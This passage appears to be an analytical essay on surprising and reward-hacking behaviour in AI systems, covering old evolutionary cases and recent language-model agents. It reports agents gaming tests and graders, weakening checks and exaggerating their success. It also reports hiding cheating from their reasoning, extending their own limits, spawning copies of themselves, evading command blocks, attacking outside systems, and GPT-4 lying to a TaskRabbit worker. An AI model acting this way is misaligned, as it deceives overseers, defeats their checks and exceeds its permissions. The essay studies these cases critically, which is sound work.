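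The three collections are not independent, so appearing in two of them does not make a case better established. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped lead both the first and the most recent, Krakovna co-wrote the most recent, and her own list drew on Lehman's.

Not every entry is a failure. One of Lehman and colleagues' four categories covers results that resemble biology. In 1990 Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that competed for processor time. He expected to tinker with it, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves, and then programs immune to the parasites. This was a success, since Ray had hoped that interesting life would eventually emerge. Lehman and colleagues still count the speed of the result, the variety of behaviour and the programs'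 use of one another's code as surprises.

### Selection and hindsight

Suppose that a field has run N experiments, that a fraction s of them surprised someone, and that people submit a fraction r of the surprises when asked. The number of submissions is then

N × s × r

Lehman and colleagues received 90 reports of surprising results. That number would fit 10,000 experiments of which 1.8 percent were surprising, if people reported half of the surprises, or 1,000 experiments of which 90 percent were surprising, if people reported a tenth of them. Nobody knows how many experiments there were or what share of the surprises people reported, so the collection provides almost no evidence of how often experiments produce surprises.

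The collection also contains no successful forecasts, because nobody would have submitted an anecdote about a robot that learned to walk just as its designer expected. So the cases can't show how well researchers predict results, even within the field that produced them. Lehman and colleagues, who know the field well but did not measure this, remark that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although the first experiments in a new simulation still produce comical results.

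Dharna and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that their collection demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". It shows that such behaviour is widespread, but not how often it occurs. The cases come from several kinds of learning algorithm, from games, robots and laboratories, and from more than thirty years of work if we include the older collection. Surprise is therefore not peculiar to evolutionary algorithms or to one careless team.

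There could still be many more surprises than the collections include. Lehman and colleagues explain that a researcher who finds a loophole usually closes it, runs the experiment again and publishes only the final version. Journals expect this, and reviewers often penalise papers that do otherwise. Researchers then share the surprise only informally, if at all, such as in a joke at a conference.

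Hindsight bias leads readers to think each surprise was easier to foresee than it was. Someone who already knows that a tall pole scores well by falling over finds it hard to imagine not having thought of it. This doesn't cancel out the effect of selection, which distorts a different judgement by making surprises look more frequent than the evidence warrants. Reading many cases together partly corrects for hindsight, because it is easy to say that a designer should have closed a particular loophole but harder to believe that you would have thought of all 60.

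Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. The answers would indicate what share of all experiments produce surprises, but they would depend on researchers remembering what they had expected, and hindsight affects memory. Written forecasts would be better evidence. For a year, a laboratory could ask its members to write down before every training run what strategy they expected the agent to learn, and then publish all the results, including the unsurprising ones.

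### Surprises without simulated physics

Many of the famous cases come from simulated physics, but Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is the best-known evidence that unexpected solutions also occur outside simulators. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, calls his method "intrinsic" hardware evolution because it scores each candidate circuit by measuring it on a real chip instead of simulating it.

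The final circuit occupied a grid of 10 by 10 cells and told two signals apart. Thompson could fix most of the cells at a constant value without harm, but a few mattered even though no connection led from them to the working part of the circuit. Lehman and colleagues point out that the success was no great surprise, since Thompson had hoped for it, but the way the circuit worked was surprising. Digital designers treat an unconnected cell as absent, which is a safe simplification in ordinary chips. The search did not use this simplification and kept whatever raised the measured score, including stray electromagnetic effects and the quirks of that one chip.

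Dharna and colleagues retell a similar case from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, on a board of transistors joined by programmable switches. They left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio that used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

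The score was based on only 2 milliseconds of output at a time, which is 50 cycles at the target frequency. A stray signal that held steady for that long could pass as the output of an oscillator. A longer sample would probably have exposed it, but the researchers saw no reason to take one because they assumed that the circuit generated its own output.

Krakovna and colleagues think the problem comes from assumptions like this rather than from simulator bugs. In their view, simulator exploits are therefore relevant to machines in the real world, even though there is no simulator there to exploit. They call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction". A designer always works with a simplified picture of the task, and the agent's reward may depend on something the picture leaves out, such as a rounding error, a computer in the next room, or a security hole in the software behind a road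 network.

Explaining surprises by false assumptions risks circularity, because every surprise involves a false assumption by definition, and knowing this does not show which assumption to check. Krakovna and colleagues make a more informative claim when they add that false assumptions become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. They offer no measurements, but the radio supports their claim. Everything that can affect a score in a simulator is somewhere in the code, but in a laboratory other people's electrical equipment can affect it too.

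They also single out the assumption that the agent cannot change the specification itself, which is usually true in a closed simulator and often false outside it. A reward function in the real world is a file on some computer, and an agent may be able to access it. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, provides a small example. Lehman and colleagues report that in one experiment it scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and because the test then had nothing to compare output against, it gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

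Deleting a file took no intelligence. The candidates were programs with random changes, and the exploit was possible because the range of things they could do included deleting files.

### Old failures in newer models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning. A language-model agent can also issue commands, for example to run a program or open a web page, and it receives the results as new text.

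Some of the failures reported in these models closely resemble the older ones. Dharna and colleagues recount an accident at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team trained an early GPT model too far against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Every story the model wrote began to move towards a wedding party, whatever the opening. In at least one case, the model broke off and started a new story about a wedding. Christiano's explanation is that a weak sentiment model predicts happiness more confidently for weddings than for other happy events, so a wedding gets the highest score however the story begins.

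Something similar happened much later in a commercial product. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The company then trained new models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit. The curves that predict when training against a reward model starts to do harm would not have predicted this particular habit.

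In other cases a language model was one part of a larger search. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of progress to reward an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of games, far better than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which makes the player hallucinate, so that every nearby monster changes its appearance at random at each step. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success recorded one.

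Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this trick. Klissarov's team suspects that the language model's guidance helped the search explore rarer parts of the game. If so, a better method may find exploits in a task where none have appeared for years.

Language models also act as judges, which a search can exploit. A system called ACES was designed to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of skills. One model wrote the puzzles, and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. When the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments at the top of its code that claimed advanced skills the code did not use. The second model copied these claims into its labels, and the archive filled up with trivial puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

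The evidence does not establish that the first model was lying, although Dharna and colleagues describe it that way. The archive needed puzzles with new labels, and a misleading comment was enough to get a puzzle a new label, so the process would have favoured such comments whether or not the model represented them as false.

### Counting attempts instead of stories

Rogero's report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. It summarises other people's findings, and Rogero chose which to include. But many of those findings are rates based on a known set of attempts, which the collections lack.

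METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published one set of rates in June 2025. It gave a model a programming task and varied the instructions.

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

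The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per instruction. If so, the largest drop below the original rate is a difference of two attempts, and the unexpected rise to 95 percent is a difference of three. The table is good evidence that none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour, though differences this small tell us little about which wording works best.

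Later results vary a great deal with the test. In early 2026 METR found that the model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. Anthropic, the model's developer, examined its runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and documented 18 attempts to identify the test and recover the answers. Two of those attempts succeeded.

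The coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming test, and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. This counts as cheating because the test is meant to measure whether the model can work out the fix itself, though many working programmers would look up a published one.

These cases all come from tests, where agents may behave differently than they do in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real programming sessions. It found frequent cases in which an agent exaggerated its success or weakened a check on its work, and rated nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe. This figure is the closest to a failure rate in ordinary use, but it covers only one set of sessions and depends on what Transluce counted as severe.

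### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero reports mixed evidence on whether the next model will cheat more than the last. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same general trend, but the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. A third study, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheat less.

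These results may not conflict. A model that can solve a task properly has no need to cheat on it. If a model solves a fraction c of tasks honestly and cheats on a fraction e of the rest, its overall rate of cheating is

(1 − c) × e

Which of two models cheats more can depend on how hard the test is. For example, a weaker model might cheat on a fifth of the tasks it can't solve, and a stronger one on two fifths. If they honestly solve 50 and 80 percent of an easy test, the weaker model cheats on 10 percent of all tasks and the stronger on 8 percent. If they honestly solve 20 and 40 percent of a hard test, the weaker model cheats on 16 percent and the stronger on 24 percent. Results from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman are consistent with this, since some models that did not exploit the standard tasks began to do so on harder versions.

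Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it estimates a model would succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people on it, then tests the model on tasks of many lengths. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. According to Rogero, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

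A made-up example shows how the scoring can matter so much. Suppose that the chance of success p on a task of length t follows

p/(1 − p) = √(H/t)

where H is the time horizon. On 16-hour tasks, let 45 of 100 attempts succeed honestly, 30 pass by cheating and 25 fail. If cheating counts as failure, p is 0.45 and H is about 11 hours. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, p is 45/70 and H is about 52 hours. If cheating counts as success, p is 0.75 and H is 144 hours. The square root is responsible for most of the spread. When success falls off slowly with length, a modest change in the success rate moves the halfway point a long way.

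The score was usually the easiest thing to forecast for the simulated agents, but here people have to agree on what counts as success before there is a single score to predict.

### What learning from human text changes

Learning from people gives an agent some of the assumptions that simulated agents lack, which can steer it towards the intended solution. OpenAI trained an agent to play the building game Minecraft, first on many videos of human play and then with reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues explain that the agent still found a glitch. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the window, the item appeared in its inventory without being made. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it, so the agent never made the real crafting table that it needed for a pickaxe.

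A second version, trained only on the first few minutes of human games, did not have this problem. People spend those minutes making basic tools, and the researchers think the narrower training gave this agent a stronger habit of making them properly. Knowing what an agent has learned from people can therefore help a forecaster predict its behaviour, if that learning covers the situation being forecast.

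Language-model agents often take familiar shortcuts, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program, searching for the answer key, or tampering with the marking software. A teacher or an experienced programmer could have listed these in advance, but would have found it much harder to predict twitching limbs and yellow mould. However, a model trained on text about marking software can interfere with it in far more ways than an evolved program can.

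Human text may also affect what an agent learns from a successful shortcut. Anthropic found that when a model learned to reward hack in training, it became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the wider effects were much smaller. Nobody fully understands why, and later work found gaps in this method.

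Nothing in the brick-stacking experiment suggested that an arm that flipped a brick would misbehave elsewhere. A language model that takes a shortcut may misbehave elsewhere, and this seems to depend on whether its instructions presented the shortcut as allowed. Someone who studied only the reward function would have missed this, because the reward was the same either way.

### Models that describe their own shortcuts

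Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Thaman found that models explicitly justified the exploit in 72 percent of the episodes with reward hacking, often as legitimate problem-solving. A person or another program can read the reasoning and sometimes learn of a shortcut before the agent takes it, a warning that designers of simulated robots don't get.

The other 28 percent contained no such justification, and developers can accidentally make cheating harder to detect. Researchers at OpenAI found that when training penalised a model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Dharna and colleagues regard how far anyone can trust written reasoning as an open question.

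A model that says a shortcut is unwanted can identify the designer's intention, but it may still take the shortcut. Rogero cites cases in which models noted in their reasoning that they had been told not to cheat, then cheated anyway. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how the model o3 behaved when the human instructions and the grading program favoured different answers. It tended to choose the answer favoured by the grading program, and did so more as training went on.

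Some models can also tell that they are being tested. In 2024 Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus about it. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. Dharna and colleagues note that the model did not exploit anything by saying this. But anyone who forecasts behaviour from tests assumes that the agent will act the same way afterwards, and this assumption is less safe if the agent can recognise a test.

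### Less bounded settings

Designers could list everything a hide-and-seek agent might change, because its actions could affect only the arena, but they can't do this for an agent that can run commands on a computer. The AI Scientist, a system that conducts and writes up machine-learning experiments, edited its own code to extend a two-hour limit on one experiment to four hours. In another run, it added a command that launched a new copy of itself, which launched another, and so on. Its developers wanted it to edit code, but its permission to do so also covered the code that set its limits.

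Removing one option does not always help. When Qwen's developers blocked certain commands for fetching code from GitHub, their agents tried to get round the block by using other commands. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of several other victims.

The setting can include people as well. In 2023 a tester working with GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps automated programs out. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model wrote a reply saying that it had a vision impairment. The model came up with this excuse itself, but as Dharna and colleagues point out, the researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and typed the messages. The version that spread most widely left out most of what the people did, and early news reports described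 a model that had hired a human on its own initiative. This is a good reason to be careful with anecdotes.

Running a copy of the agent works well in a simulator but is less useful in such settings. A developer can replay a programming task on an isolated computer, but nobody can reset a live website or a person's mood to a saved state, and the TaskRabbit worker might have asked a different question on another day.
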